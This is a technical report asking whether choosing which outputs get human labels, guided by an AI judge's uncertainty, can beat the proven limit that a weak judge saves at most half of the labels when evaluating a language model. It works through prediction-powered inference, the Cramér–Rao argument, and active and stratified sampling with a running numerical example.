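# Can uncertainty-guided human labelling save more than half the labels when the AI judge is weak?

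## Estimating a model's score from human labels and an AI judge

Developers evaluate a language model by scoring its outputs on a large set of test prompts. A program can score the outputs when the prompts have an answer key. Much of what people ask of models has no key, so the trusted score comes from a person who reads the output. This is slow, and expensive if the reader has to be an expert. Evaluators therefore often use a second language model as an AI judge, which is cheap but makes mistakes. A family of statistical methods combines the two sources, using a few hundred human scores to remove the judge's systematic error and many thousands of judge scores to gain precision.

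*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades saves at most half of the human labels when people label a random selection of outputs. The theorem does not cover evaluators who choose which outputs to label, for instance by picking those on which the judge is least certain. Whether choosing outputs this way can save more than half of the labels is an open question.

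### The task

Suppose a company wants to know how often its new model answers correctly. It has the model's outputs on 20,000 questions and money for 900 human labels, each 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is not. The AI judge also gives each of the 20,000 outputs a score of 0 or 1, called the verdict. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the typical arrangement as a large set with verdicts only and a small one with both verdicts and human labels.

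The goal is to estimate the model score b, the share of the model's outputs that human labels would mark as correct. The judge accuracy a is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the human label (Dorner and co-authors call it agreement). Here, a judge is weak if a is at least one half and no higher than b.

The same set-up fits other kinds of test. A label of 1 can mean that a response was safe, or that a reader preferred it to a rival model's response. The human label always counts as the truth by definition, so an estimate of b is an estimate of what the human labellers would say, and it reflects their tastes. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DSArena*, collected users' votes on pairs of data-analysis reports and had three AI judges vote on 500 of the pairs. In 37 of these, the judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other the more correct analysis.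 Users chose the more correct one only 40.5% of the time.

Bias is the average difference between the estimate and b over many repetitions of the whole procedure, and variance measures how far the estimates scatter around their own average. The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as b.

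### Human labels alone

The simplest procedure ignores the judge. The company draws n outputs at random, has people label them, and averages the labels. This estimate is unbiased. A 0/1 label has variance b(1 − b), so the average of n independent labels has variance b(1 − b)/n. With b = 0.9 and n = 900, the variance is 0.09/900 = 0.0001 and the standard error is 0.01. The company can report 90%, plus or minus about two percentage points, at 95% confidence.

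Two points is a lot when leading models differ by one or two. If a rival's true score is 91% and the company measures it the same way on a separate sample, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.014, which is larger than the gap between the true scores. Halving the standard error of each estimate would take four times the labels, 3,600 instead of 900.

### Why verdicts alone mislead

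Averaging the 20,000 verdicts instead makes the variance almost vanish and leaves the bias. Let p be the chance that the judge marks a correct output as correct, and q the chance that it marks a wrong output as wrong. The expected share of favourable verdicts is

bp + (1 − b)(1 − q),

which equals b only if the judge makes no mistakes or its two kinds of mistake happen to cancel. Take a judge with p = 0.9 and q = 0.6 and a model with b = 0.9. The judge's accuracy is 0.87, so it is a weak judge, though not obviously a bad one. The expected share of favourable verdicts is 0.81 + 0.04 = 0.85. With 20,000 verdicts the standard error is about 0.0025, and the company would report 85%, give or take half a point, for a model that scores 90%.

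A bias of five points would do little harm to a ranking if it were the same for every model, but nothing guarantees that it is. Dorner and colleagues proved that the order can reverse completely. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. Model A answers those 80 and 5 more correctly, and model B answers the same 80 and 10 more. B is more accurate, but when the models are scored against the judge's answers, their extra correct answers are the only ones counted as errors, so A scores 95 and B scores 90.

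That case was built to show the effect, and the damage was milder with real models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Dorner and co-authors let Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of the questions correctly, grade the ten leading models of July 2024. The resulting ranking was badly scrambled, though not reversed. They also showed that a judge with accuracy a can overrate one model by as much as 1 − a and underrate another by the same amount, so accuracy alone guarantees the correct order only for models more than 2(1 − a) apart. To guarantee the order of two models two points apart, the judge would have to be right more than 99% of the time. But the ranking also depends on where the errors fall, and a simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, preserved the MMLU ranking almost perfectly.

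Recent judges still have this problem. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five recent models judge 4,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous responses. The rank correlation between the judge's ordering of nine systems and the users' ordering (1 would be a perfect match) ranged from 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In DSArena, the three judges each matched 66% to 67% of the human votes, but the correlation between their rankings and the human one ranged from 0.46 to 0.64. Both studies have only one vote per contest, so part of the disagreement must be noise in the votes, but that noise can hardly explain why judges compared with the same votes differ so much from each other.

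A safe correction needs human labels on outputs of the model under test, rather than values of p and q measured on an earlier model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tried sharing a correction between two models on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The judge, Mistral Large, was much better at telling right from wrong in one model's answers than in the other's. Its p + q − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. The shared correction produced a confident estimate of the difference between the models' scores, but it put the better model behind.

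### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a correction of this kind. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it under that name in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for any machine-learned predictor, with no assumptions about its quality. Song, Kluger and colleagues point out in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) that survey statisticians already had the same formula for means and called it the difference estimator.

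The estimate is the sum of two averages. The first is the judge's mean verdict over all 20,000 outputs, which is about 0.85 in the example. The second is the mean of human label minus verdict over the 900 outputs that have both. About 810 of these are correct and 90 are wrong. The judge marks 729 of the correct ones and 36 of the wrong ones as correct, 765 in all, so the mean difference is (810 − 765)/900 = 0.05 and the estimate is 0.90. The estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, because the 900 outputs are a random sample, so the judge's average error on them equals, in expectation, its average error on all 20,000.

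The correction removes the bias but does not necessarily save labels. With so many verdicts, nearly all the variance comes from the correction, which depends on the difference between label and verdict. Here that difference has variance 0.13 − 0.05² = 0.1275, compared with 0.09 for the label alone, so the standard error rises from 0.010 to about 0.012. The company would have got a more precise estimate from the human labels alone, even though the judge is right 87% of the time.

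The remedy is to trust the verdicts only in part. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, put a weight λ on them:

estimate = mean label of the 900 + λ × (mean verdict of all 20,000 − mean verdict of the 900).

The bracket compares the labelled sample with the whole pool. If the judge scores the 900 labelled outputs higher than the rest, the sample is probably better than the pool as a whole, and the formula moves the human average down a little. Setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels, and λ = 1 gives plain PPI. The bracket is zero on average, so any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased, and the evaluator can choose the λ that minimises the estimate's variance. The best λ is the covariance of label and verdict divided by the variance of the verdict. In the example it is 0.045/0.1275, or about 0.35, and the standard error falls to 0.0091. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to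 the labels, the best λ is zero and the estimate uses the human labels alone.

In theory, then, a judge can never make the estimate worse, but in practice the evaluator has to estimate λ from the same few human labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed data with n human labels, the correlation between judge and label must exceed 1/√(n − 2) before the weighted estimate beats human labels alone. That threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.03 for 900. The formula for 0/1 labels is more complicated but behaves similarly, and the judge in the example, with a correlation of 0.42, is well above the threshold at 900 labels. The paper also finds that estimating λ and the score on the same labels tends to give confidence intervals that are too narrow. Splitting the labels and using one half to set the weight for the other avoids this.

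### The savings factor

The savings factor is the variance of the estimate from n uniformly drawn human labels alone, divided by the variance of the estimate from n human labels plus the judge. Dorner and co-authors call it the sample efficiency factor. Because variance is proportional to 1/n, the factor is also how many times as many labels the company would need to get the same variance without the judge. In the example it is 0.0001/0.000083, or 1.20, so 900 labels with the judge's verdicts give the same variance as about 1,080 labels without them.

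The share of labels saved is one minus the inverse of the factor. A factor of 1.2 saves about 17% and a factor of 2 saves half, so saving more than half requires a factor above 2. When verdicts far outnumber labels, the share saved is close to the squared correlation between the human and automatic scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) uses this approximation to rate automatic metrics for machine translation. The example's judge has a squared correlation of 0.18, so even an unlimited supply of verdicts would raise the factor only from 1.20 to 1.21. Because the correlation is squared, a judge that is reliably wrong would save as many labels as one that is reliably right.

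Accuracy predicts the factor poorly. A judge that marked every output as correct would have an accuracy of 0.9 on this model, higher than the 0.87 above, but would save no labels because its verdicts wouldn't distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones. With uniform sampling, the factor is at most 2 for every weak judge (the two-fold bound).

### Which outputs to label, and the choice of reference

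Under uniform sampling, every output is equally likely to receive a human label. The labelled outputs therefore differ from the others only by chance, so the judge's errors on them can be used to estimate its errors on the rest.

In stratified sampling, the evaluator sorts the items into groups called strata, for example by subject or by the judge's score, and decides how many human labels each stratum gets. The estimate weights each stratum's average by that stratum's share of all items, so labelling a larger fraction of one stratum does not bias the result.

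Active sampling makes each item's chance of receiving a human label depend on how uncertain the judge is about it. Zrnic and Candès (2024) developed it in *Active Statistical Inference* for estimation with machine-learned predictions. Their estimator divides each correction by the item's chance of selection, which keeps the estimate unbiased, and it reduces to PPI when all the chances are equal.

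When the sampling method can vary, the savings factor depends on which baseline's variance is in the numerator. Suppose that 900 uniformly sampled human labels give a variance of 0.00010, 900 human labels stratified by the judge's score give 0.00008, and a more elaborate procedure gives 0.00006. The elaborate procedure then has a savings factor of 1.67 against uniform sampling and 1.33 against stratified sampling. Both are valid, but the first measures everything the judge's scores contribute, including through stratification, while the second measures only what the elaborate procedure adds to stratifying by those scores.

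The choice of baseline can decide whether a method looks worthwhile. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested a form of active sampling on 19 question-answering systems. It beat the same procedure with uniform sampling for 18 systems, but beat their standard reference, a plain average of human labels stratified by the automatic score, for only four. When Dorner and co-authors used strata, they computed a separate factor within each one to distinguish the gain due to stratifying from the gain due to the judge.

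The two-fold bound is relative to uniform human labelling without a judge, so a claim to have beaten it has to use the same baseline. The savings factors below use this baseline unless stated otherwise.

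## The proof that a weak judge saves at most half the labels

The correlation between the judge's verdicts and human labels limits the savings factor, whichever unbiased estimator the evaluator uses. A weak judge's correlation is never high enough to raise the factor above 2. Dorner and colleagues published the proof of this two-fold bound in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and revised the paper in January 2026.

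### Savings and correlation

Because label and verdict are both 0 or 1, three numbers completely describe how they occur together: the model score b and the judge's chances p and q of being right about a correct and about a wrong output. Write g for the share of favourable verdicts, bp + (1 − b)(1 − q), and ρ for the correlation of verdict and label. Then

ρ² = b(1 − b)(p + q − 1)² / (g(1 − g)).

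With n human-labelled outputs and N further outputs that have only a verdict, PPI with the best weight λ has the savings factor

1 / (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)).

More verdicts bring N/(N + n) closer to 1, so the factor can approach 1/(1 − ρ²) but cannot exceed it (Proposition 4 of the paper). A tenfold saving would require a ρ² of at least 0.9. The judge in the company's example has a ρ² of 0.18, which limits the factor to 1.21.

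The source of the ceiling is easier to see with a simpler estimator. Suppose the pool of verdicts is so large that the evaluator knows g exactly. The evaluator groups the human-labelled outputs by verdict, calculates the share of correct outputs in each of the two groups, and averages the shares with weights g and 1 − g. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, for 0/1 verdicts, this estimate has the same large-sample variance as PPI with the best weight.

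All the error in this estimate comes from the scatter of human labels inside the two groups. Let f be the share of correct outputs in the group to which an output belongs. A label in that group has variance v = f(1 − f). This is the remaining variance, the uncertainty about the human label once the evaluator has seen the verdict. The variance of the estimate is the average of v over all outputs, divided by n, whereas human labels alone give b(1 − b)/n. With unlimited verdicts, therefore,

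savings factor = b(1 − b) / (average of v).

In the company's example, 85% of the outputs have a favourable verdict. Of these, 95.3% are correct, so v is 0.045. Of the other 15%, 60% are correct, so v is 0.24. The weighted average of v is 0.0741, and 0.09/0.0741 is again 1.21.

Dorner and colleagues also proved that the squared correlation, ρ², never exceeds the absolute value of p + q − 1, and that if p + q is at least 1, it never exceeds the smaller of p and q. The share of labels saved is at most ρ², so a judge that catches only 30% of the wrong outputs saves at most 30% of the labels, even if it never rejects a correct one. In Fiedler's experiment, the judge whose p + q − 1 was 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's answers could have saved at most 9% of the labels.

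### Estimators other than PPI

Theorem 5 of the paper shows that no unbiased estimator can get more out of the same data. The proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, which gives the smallest variance an unbiased estimator can have. The bound depends on the Fisher information, which measures how much the probabilities of the possible observations change when an unknown parameter changes slightly. The more they change, the more precisely the parameter can be estimated from the data.

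With three unknown parameters, b, p and q, the information is a 3 × 3 matrix. An output with both a label and a verdict has four possible results, with probabilities bp, b(1 − p), (1 − b)(1 − q) and (1 − b)q. An output with only a verdict has two, with probabilities g and 1 − g. Each kind of output has its own information matrix, and because the observations are independent and identically distributed, the total is n times the first matrix plus N times the second. The top-left entry of the inverse of this total is the smallest variance that any unbiased estimate of b can have. Dorner and colleagues calculated this entry with computer algebra and found that it exactly equals the variance of PPI with the best weight. Therefore, no unbiased estimator can have a factor above 1/(1 − ρ²).

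The reason is that outputs with only a verdict provide information only about g, and many combinations of b, p and q produce the same g. More verdicts make the estimate of g more precise, but only the human labels can separate the three parameters. Proposition 8 of the paper gives the extreme case. If a model has b = 0.9 and the judge ignores the outputs and returns a favourable verdict at random 90% of the time, the judge's average verdict equals b. The judge therefore has no bias, and its accuracy is 0.82, but the savings factor is 1. An evaluator who knew that the bias was zero could estimate b from the verdicts alone, but one who doesn't know this has to measure the bias with human labels, which takes as many labels as measuring b directly.

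The Cramér–Rao argument covers only estimators that are exactly unbiased for every possible b, p and q, and PPI is no longer exactly unbiased once the evaluator estimates λ from the same labels. *Efficient Inference* closes this gap for large samples by showing that no "regular, asymptotically linear" estimator has a lower variance than sorting by verdict. These are roughly the estimators whose error in large samples behaves like an average of independent contributions, one from each item.

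The same paper tested the theory on human votes from Chatbot Arena, in contests between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. It treated a random 10% of the votes as the human labels and repeated the draw 1,000 times. PPI with the best weight, the sorting estimate and maximum likelihood gave 90% confidence intervals of nearly the same average width, between 0.27 and 0.30. Plain PPI gave 0.35 to 0.44. The Rogan–Gladen correction, an older method that estimates p and q and solves for b, gave 0.76 to 0.96. A poor choice of formula can therefore make the interval much wider, but no formula can improve on the best ones.

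### The near-limit judge

The remaining step is Theorem 6, which states that a weak judge has a ρ² of at most one half. The proof is short once the condition a ≤ b is restated in terms of the judge's rejections. A judge that marked every output as correct would have accuracy b. The actual judge differs from it only on the outputs it rejects, gaining accuracy where a rejection is right and losing accuracy where it is wrong. So a is at most b exactly when at most half of the judge's rejections are right. In the company's example, the judge rejects 150 of every 1,000 outputs, and 60 of those rejections are right.

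Such a judge does best when all of its favourable verdicts and exactly half of its rejections are right. We call this the near-limit judge. For a model with b = 0.9, it marks 800 of every 1,000 outputs as correct, and all 800 are. It rejects the other 200, of which 100 are wrong and 100 are correct. Its accuracy is 0.9, equal to the model score, so it only just counts as weak. The remaining variance is 0 on 80% of the outputs and 1/4, the largest possible value, on the other 20%. The average is 0.05, so ρ² = 1 − 0.05/0.09 = 0.444 and the savings factor is 1.8.

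No weak judge does better on this model. Since its rejections are right at most half the time, f is at least one half among the outputs it rejects. The other part of the definition, that a is at least one half, ensures that f is at least one half among the outputs it accepts as well. Whenever f is at least one half,

v = f(1 − f) ≥ (1 − f)/2.

The average of 1 − f over all outputs is the share of wrong outputs, 1 − b. The average of v is therefore at least (1 − b)/2, and dividing b(1 − b) by that average gives a savings factor of at most 2b. The near-limit judge reaches 2b because its f is always 1 or one half, and the inequality is an equality at both values.

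Since b is below 1, the factor stays below 2, which is the two-fold bound (Corollary 7 of the paper). The exact limit, 2b, is considerably lower for a mediocre model. At b = 0.6 it is 1.2, so a weak judge saves at most a sixth of the labels. At b = 0.9 the saving is at most 44%, and it can come close to half only if the model is nearly perfect.

Dorner and colleagues' proof of Theorem 6 is longer. They held a and b fixed, varied q from 0 to 1, and found that ρ² is always largest at q = 0 or q = 1. At q = 0, the judge accepts every wrong output, and the factor is at most 1.125. On yes/no questions, this case includes a model that is right wherever the judge is. At q = 1, the judge accepts no wrong output. If a = b as well, this is the near-limit judge, and ρ² = (2b − 1)/(2b).

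### Graded scores

A judge can report a probability that the output is correct instead of a verdict of 0 or 1, and the evaluator can put that probability into the PPI formula. Theorem 6 no longer applies in this case, and the savings can be larger because a probability carries more information than a verdict.

Theorem 10 extends the limit to this case, with the accuracy condition applied to the recalibrated score. That score is the true probability that an output is correct, given everything the judge reports about it. It is the f of the previous paragraphs, now with one group for each grade. If 70% of the outputs that the judge scores at 0.9 are correct, their recalibrated score is 0.7.

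The condition can't use the raw scores, because they can make a judge look weaker than it is. For example, a judge might give 0.51 to every correct output and 0.49 to every wrong one. Taken literally, these scores are barely better than coin tosses, but they separate right from wrong perfectly, and an evaluator who knew this would need hardly any human labels. Recalibration changes the scores to 1 and 0.

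To compare a graded judge with the model, Dorner and colleagues used soft accuracy, which is the accuracy the judge would have if it drew each verdict at random, favourable with probability f. Such a verdict matches the label with probability f² + (1 − f)² = 1 − 2v. By the theorem, if soft accuracy is at most b, then ρ² is at most one half and the savings factor of PPI is at most 2. The proof is the same as before, because soft accuracy of at most b means that the average of v is at least (1 − b)/2. Every weak judge with 0/1 verdicts meets the condition. Some graded judges that would beat the model if they rounded f to a verdict also meet it, because soft accuracy never exceeds the accuracy after rounding.

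For graded scores, Theorem 10 covers only PPI. Three numbers no longer describe the joint distribution of score and label, and Dorner and colleagues found it too hard to extend the Cramér–Rao calculation to this case. *Efficient Inference* fills most of the gap by showing that, in large samples, the best estimator from uniformly drawn labels first replaces the judge's score with the recalibrated score. The proof of Theorem 10 bounds the correlation between the label and the recalibrated score, which is at least as high as the correlation with the raw score. Together, the two papers give a two-fold bound for graded scores that holds for every regular, asymptotically linear estimator.

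To reach that optimum, an evaluator has to estimate the recalibrated scores from human labels. This matters most when the steps between points on the judge's scale stand for unequal differences in quality. In a simulation in *Efficient Inference* with a three-point scale of this kind, PPI with the best weight gave valid but unnecessarily wide intervals. Estimating the mean human score separately for each point gave narrower intervals.

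### Judges better than the model

The ceiling on the savings factor rises gradually as the judge becomes more accurate than the model. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge's error rate is at least ε times the model's, with ε between 0 and 1, the savings factor is at most 2/ε. For graded scores the error rate is 1 minus the soft accuracy, and the result again covers PPI only. The ceiling is 2.2 for a judge that makes 10% fewer errors than the model, and 4 for one that makes half as many. A tenfold saving requires a judge that makes at most a fifth as many errors as the model.

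These ceilings are loose for judges that give only 0/1 verdicts. For a model with b = 0.9 and a judge with an accuracy of 0.95, ε is one half. The best 0/1 judge with that accuracy rejects all the wrong outputs, which are 10% of the total, and another 5% that are correct. Its savings factor is 2.7, well short of 4. A judge that can also give a grade of 0.5 can do better. If it gives 1 to 85% of the outputs, all correct, 0 to 5%, all wrong, and 0.5 to the remaining 10%, its soft accuracy is also 0.95, but its savings factor is 3.6, the highest that the proof allows for b = 0.9.

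### The assumptions

The theorem needs six assumptions, and evaluators who choose which outputs to label keep some of them and drop others.

| Assumption | Active sampling | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels fall on outputs uniformly and independently | Drops it | Drops it across strata, keeps it within each |
| The estimator is unbiased | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Nobody models how the judge's errors depend on the prompt | Drops it in choosing the outputs | Drops it as far as the strata differ |
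| Nobody knows the judge's error rates in advance | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Judging is as hard as doing the task | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| The judge is weak on average over all outputs | Still true, but no longer enough | Still true, but must also hold in every stratum |

The proof assumes uniform labelling, and the answer to this report's question depends on that assumption. Dorner and colleagues noted in the 2025 version that their "results pertain to uniform sampling rather than more sophisticated sampling strategies." In the 2026 revision, they wrote the requirement of independent, identically distributed samples into Theorem 5 and put "non-adaptive" in the heading above it. With the near-limit judge, if the company draws 900 outputs uniformly, about 720 of its human labels go to outputs on which the judge's verdict is always right.

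Active sampling gives up identical distribution because it chooses which outputs to label by the predictor's uncertainty. Zrnic and Candès note that this "breaks the i.i.d. structure" between labelled and unlabelled data (i.i.d. means independent and identically distributed). The labelled outputs are deliberately unrepresentative, so the step in the proof that adds up n equal information matrices fails. Weighting the labels to account for their chances of selection still keeps the estimator unbiased.

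Stratified sampling departs less from the theorem's assumptions. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, combined it with PPI by drawing a fixed number of labels from each stratum and giving each stratum its own weight λ. They call this a "fundamentally different sampling model" from ordinary PPI because the outputs are all independent but share a distribution only within a stratum. But the labels within each stratum are still a uniform sample, so Theorem 5 applies there unchanged, and no unbiased estimator of that stratum's score can beat PPI with the best weight.

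Theorem 5 assumes that the estimator ignores the prompts. It treats the judge as a black box, and the estimator uses only labels and verdicts. If the judge were reliable on some subjects and poor on others, an estimator that also used the subject or length of a question could do better, even with labels sampled uniformly. *Efficient Inference* gives the form of the best estimator for this case, in which the recalibrated score depends on both the prompt and the verdict. Active sampling uses the same kind of information earlier, to choose which items to label. For numerical labels, Zrnic and Candès train a second model on past data to predict the size of the first model's error on each item.

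Knowing the judge's error rates in advance would remove the ceiling without any change to the sampling. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proves that with exactly known rates the factor is 1 + (N/n)ρ², which grows without limit as the judge gives more verdicts. In the company's example, it is 4.7 instead of 1.2. The paper also proves that wrong rates leave a bias that more data can't remove. When Shen and colleagues instead estimated limits on the rates from the human labels, the mean squared error fell by up to about 9%, or 30% with strata based on the judge's confidence.

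Dorner and colleagues expected a judge to save more than half the labels, even for the best models, on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. The limit of half also applies to crowdworkers who stand in for experts, if their majority verdict is less accurate than the model they grade.

A judge can also score lower than the model on a test without being a weak judge. Suppose the judge grades multiple-choice answers by comparing them with its own. When both answers are wrong but different, the judge correctly rejects the model's answer. If the judge answers 85% of the questions correctly and the model 88%, and they give different wrong answers to another 4%, the judge's verdicts are right 89% of the time. This is above the model's score, and the ceiling is 2.2 instead of 2. This cannot happen when questions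 have only two possible answers, because two wrong answers are then always the same.

The last assumption is that the judge is weak on average, but such a judge can still be more accurate than the model in some subjects. Suppose a test is half mathematics and half history. The model scores 0.75 in mathematics and 0.95 in history, while the judge's accuracy is 0.9 in mathematics and 0.7 in history. The judge is weak over the whole test, at 0.8 against the model's 0.85. In mathematics, however, it makes only 0.4 times as many errors as the model, which raises the ceiling for that stratum to 5. Dorner and colleagues found few such cases when they used the subjects of MMLU as strata. They conceded that stratified PPI might obtain a "somewhat better" factor in this way, but did not derive a limit for it.

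## How far the limit moves when labels are not drawn uniformly

Choosing which outputs to label raises the limit on the savings factor for a weak judge from 2b to b/(1 − b). For a model with b = 0.9, the limit rises from 1.8 to 9. For a model that is right less than two thirds of the time (b < 2/3), the new limit is below 2, so even the best choice of outputs saves less than half the labels. Both results follow from the variance of the active estimator.

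### The active estimator

Suppose the judge has scored M outputs and the evaluator can pay for about n human labels. Write s for the judge's score of an output, y for the human label it would receive, and π for its chance of receiving one. The evaluator sets π for every output and then flips a coin with that bias to decide whether to label it. Zrnic and Candès let an unlabelled output contribute its score s to the estimate, and a labelled output contribute

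s + (y − s)/π.

The estimate is the average of all M contributions.

Dividing by π, the chance that an output is labelled, lets each labelled output represent similar ones that nobody labelled. Suppose the judge scores an output 0.95, the output has a 2% chance of being labelled, and a human labeller finds it wrong. The correction is −0.95/0.02 = −47.5, which lowers the estimated average over 20,000 outputs by 0.24 percentage points. If the evaluator had spread 900 labels uniformly, each output would have had a 4.5% chance of being labelled, and the same finding would have lowered the estimate by only 0.11 points.

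The estimator is unbiased because the correction (y − s)/π is applied with probability π, so on average it adds y − s to the judge's score s, which gives y. This holds even if the judge's scores are useless and the labelling probabilities are badly chosen, as long as every probability is above zero and known to the evaluator. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes a "doubly robust" estimator from the missing-data literature for the same purpose. It is right if either the predictions or the labelling probabilities are right, and here the evaluator sets the probabilities.

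*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested this protection on a related method, whose confidence intervals are meant to hold whenever the evaluator stops labelling. In one test, all the judges' scores pointed the wrong way on the same items, about 8% of the total. The intervals still held, because their validity depends on the random choice of items for human review. The quality of the judges affects only how many labels the method needs.

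That number depends on the variance, which Zrnic and Candès give as

variance = (1/M) × [variance of y + average of (y − s)² × (1/π − 1)].

If people labelled every output, π would be 1 and only the first term would remain. Each output that may go unlabelled adds a penalty, which is large when the judge's error is large and the chance of a label is small.

### The best sampling chances

Only the average of (y − s)²/π depends on the labelling chances. The evaluator doesn't know y in advance, so they substitute the expected squared error given the judge's report. This expected error is v + (f − s)², where f is the recalibrated score and v = f(1 − f). It falls to its minimum, v, when the evaluator uses f as the prediction. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) makes the same substitution for 0/1 labels.

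The budget fixes the average of π at n/M. A small increase in one output's π reduces the penalty at a rate of v/π². If this rate differed between two outputs, the evaluator could lower the variance by shifting some chance to the output with the higher rate. The rates are equal at the optimum, so π is proportional to √v. An output with v = 0.25 should have five times the chance of one with v = 0.01. Zrnic and Candès state the rule in general form, with chances proportional to the square root of the expected squared error.

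Putting the two sets of chances into the variance formula gives, when M is much larger than n,

uniform sampling: (average of v)/n

best active sampling: (average of √v)²/n.

The average of v equals the squared average of √v plus the variance of √v. Active sampling therefore multiplies the savings factor of uniform sampling by

1 + (standard deviation of √v / mean of √v)².

The ratio in brackets is the coefficient of variation of √v. If the judge is equally unsure about every output, the ratio is zero and active sampling gains nothing, however good or bad the judge is. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion by deriving the best rule for spending a budget on cheap and expensive ratings. The rule becomes a fixed sampling rate when the cheap rater's expected error is the same for every output.

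The gain can be large when the judge's uncertainty is concentrated in a few outputs. If v is 1/4 for a share w of the outputs and 0 for the rest, active sampling multiplies the savings factor by 1/w.

The judge in the company's example is far from this extreme. Its √v is 0.21 on the 85% of outputs it accepts and 0.49 on the 15% it rejects. The average is 0.253, whose square is 0.064, so the savings factor is 0.09/0.064 = 1.40, compared with 1.21 under uniform sampling. The company saves 29% of its labels instead of 17% by making each rejected output 2.3 times as likely to be labelled as an accepted one.

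### Why the square root matters

The evaluator needs to know √v only up to a common factor, and moderate errors reduce the savings only a little. In the company's example, the savings factor stays above 1.3 if rejected outputs are 1.5 to 4 times as likely as accepted ones to be labelled. But a commonly used measure of uncertainty gives a ratio well outside this range.

For 0/1 labels, Zrnic and Candès measure uncertainty as twice the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability that the label is 1. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) list both this measure and √(p(1 − p)), which they note comes from Neyman allocation. When both are scaled to a maximum of 1, they are equal at p = 0.5 and p = 1, but the first is much smaller near certainty. At p = 0.99, the first is 0.02 and the second is about 0.20.

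For a weak judge, the difference can cancel the whole saving. Suppose the evaluator knows f exactly, uses it as the prediction, and sets chances in proportion to the smaller of f and 1 − f. With 0/1 verdicts from a weak judge, f is always at least one half, so the chances are proportional to 1 − f. If f is also below 1 everywhere, the variance times n is

(average of 1 − f) × (average of v/(1 − f)) = (1 − b) × (average of f) = b(1 − b).

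This equals the variance of human labels alone. In the company's example, each rejected output is 8.5 times as likely to be labelled as an accepted one. Accepted outputs get only 360 of the 900 labels, too few to measure the small share of errors among so many outputs, and the savings factor falls from 1.40 to 1.

Both papers avoid this by mixing in uniform sampling. Zrnic and Candès set each item's chance of being labelled to a weighted average of the active and uniform chances. They use a weight of one half when they process the data in sequence, and Wu and colleagues use the same weight. In the company's example, this lowers the ratio of chances from 8.5 to 3.4 and raises the savings factor to 1.36, close to the best possible. Mixing also limits the damage from a bad measure of uncertainty, because every chance is at least half the uniform chance and so the variance is at most about twice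 that of uniform sampling with the same predictions.

In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) estimate the judge's errors and choose the mixture of uniform and active sampling that minimises the resulting variance. In large samples, their estimator is no worse than either uniform or purely active sampling, provided that the estimated best mixture converges to the right value. When the error estimates may be poor, they minimise the largest variance over a range of possible mistakes in those estimates.

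Ma and Candès instead keep the uncertainty score and fit a smooth curve that converts it into the chance that an output gets a human label. They choose the curve that minimises the estimated variance. This could fix a score that ranks outputs correctly but has the wrong shape near certainty.

### Neyman allocation for strata

Stratified sampling leads to the same formulas. If each stratum contains all outputs with the same recalibrated score, a stratum with a share w of the pool and m labels adds w²v/m to the variance of the stratified average. With quotas proportional to w, the total variance is (average of v)/n, the same as for uniform sampling with the recalibrated score. Neyman allocation sets quotas proportional to w√v, which gives a total variance of (average of √v)²/n. Under this allocation, the company would give 639 of its 900 labels to accepted outputs and 261 to rejected ones,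 and would reach the same factor of 1.40.

Real strata usually contain outputs with different values of f. The variance of the human labels in such a stratum is the average of v plus the variance of f. The variance of f arises because the strata are coarse, and it has to be included when setting Neyman quotas. Liu and colleagues therefore add the two terms when they predict a stratum's variance from the judge's scores. They also give the exact error for a finite pool, which replaces 1/m with 1/m minus 1 over the size of the stratum, so a fully labelled stratum adds no error.

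Strata with quotas fix the number of labels, whereas coin flips leave it to chance. Whether this matters depends on the predictions. Suppose an evaluator without a judge sets s = 0 for every output and labels each output with the same probability. The estimate is then the number of labelled outputs found to be correct, divided by the expected rather than the actual number of labels. Its variance is about b/n, which at b = 0.9 is ten times the variance of the ordinary average.

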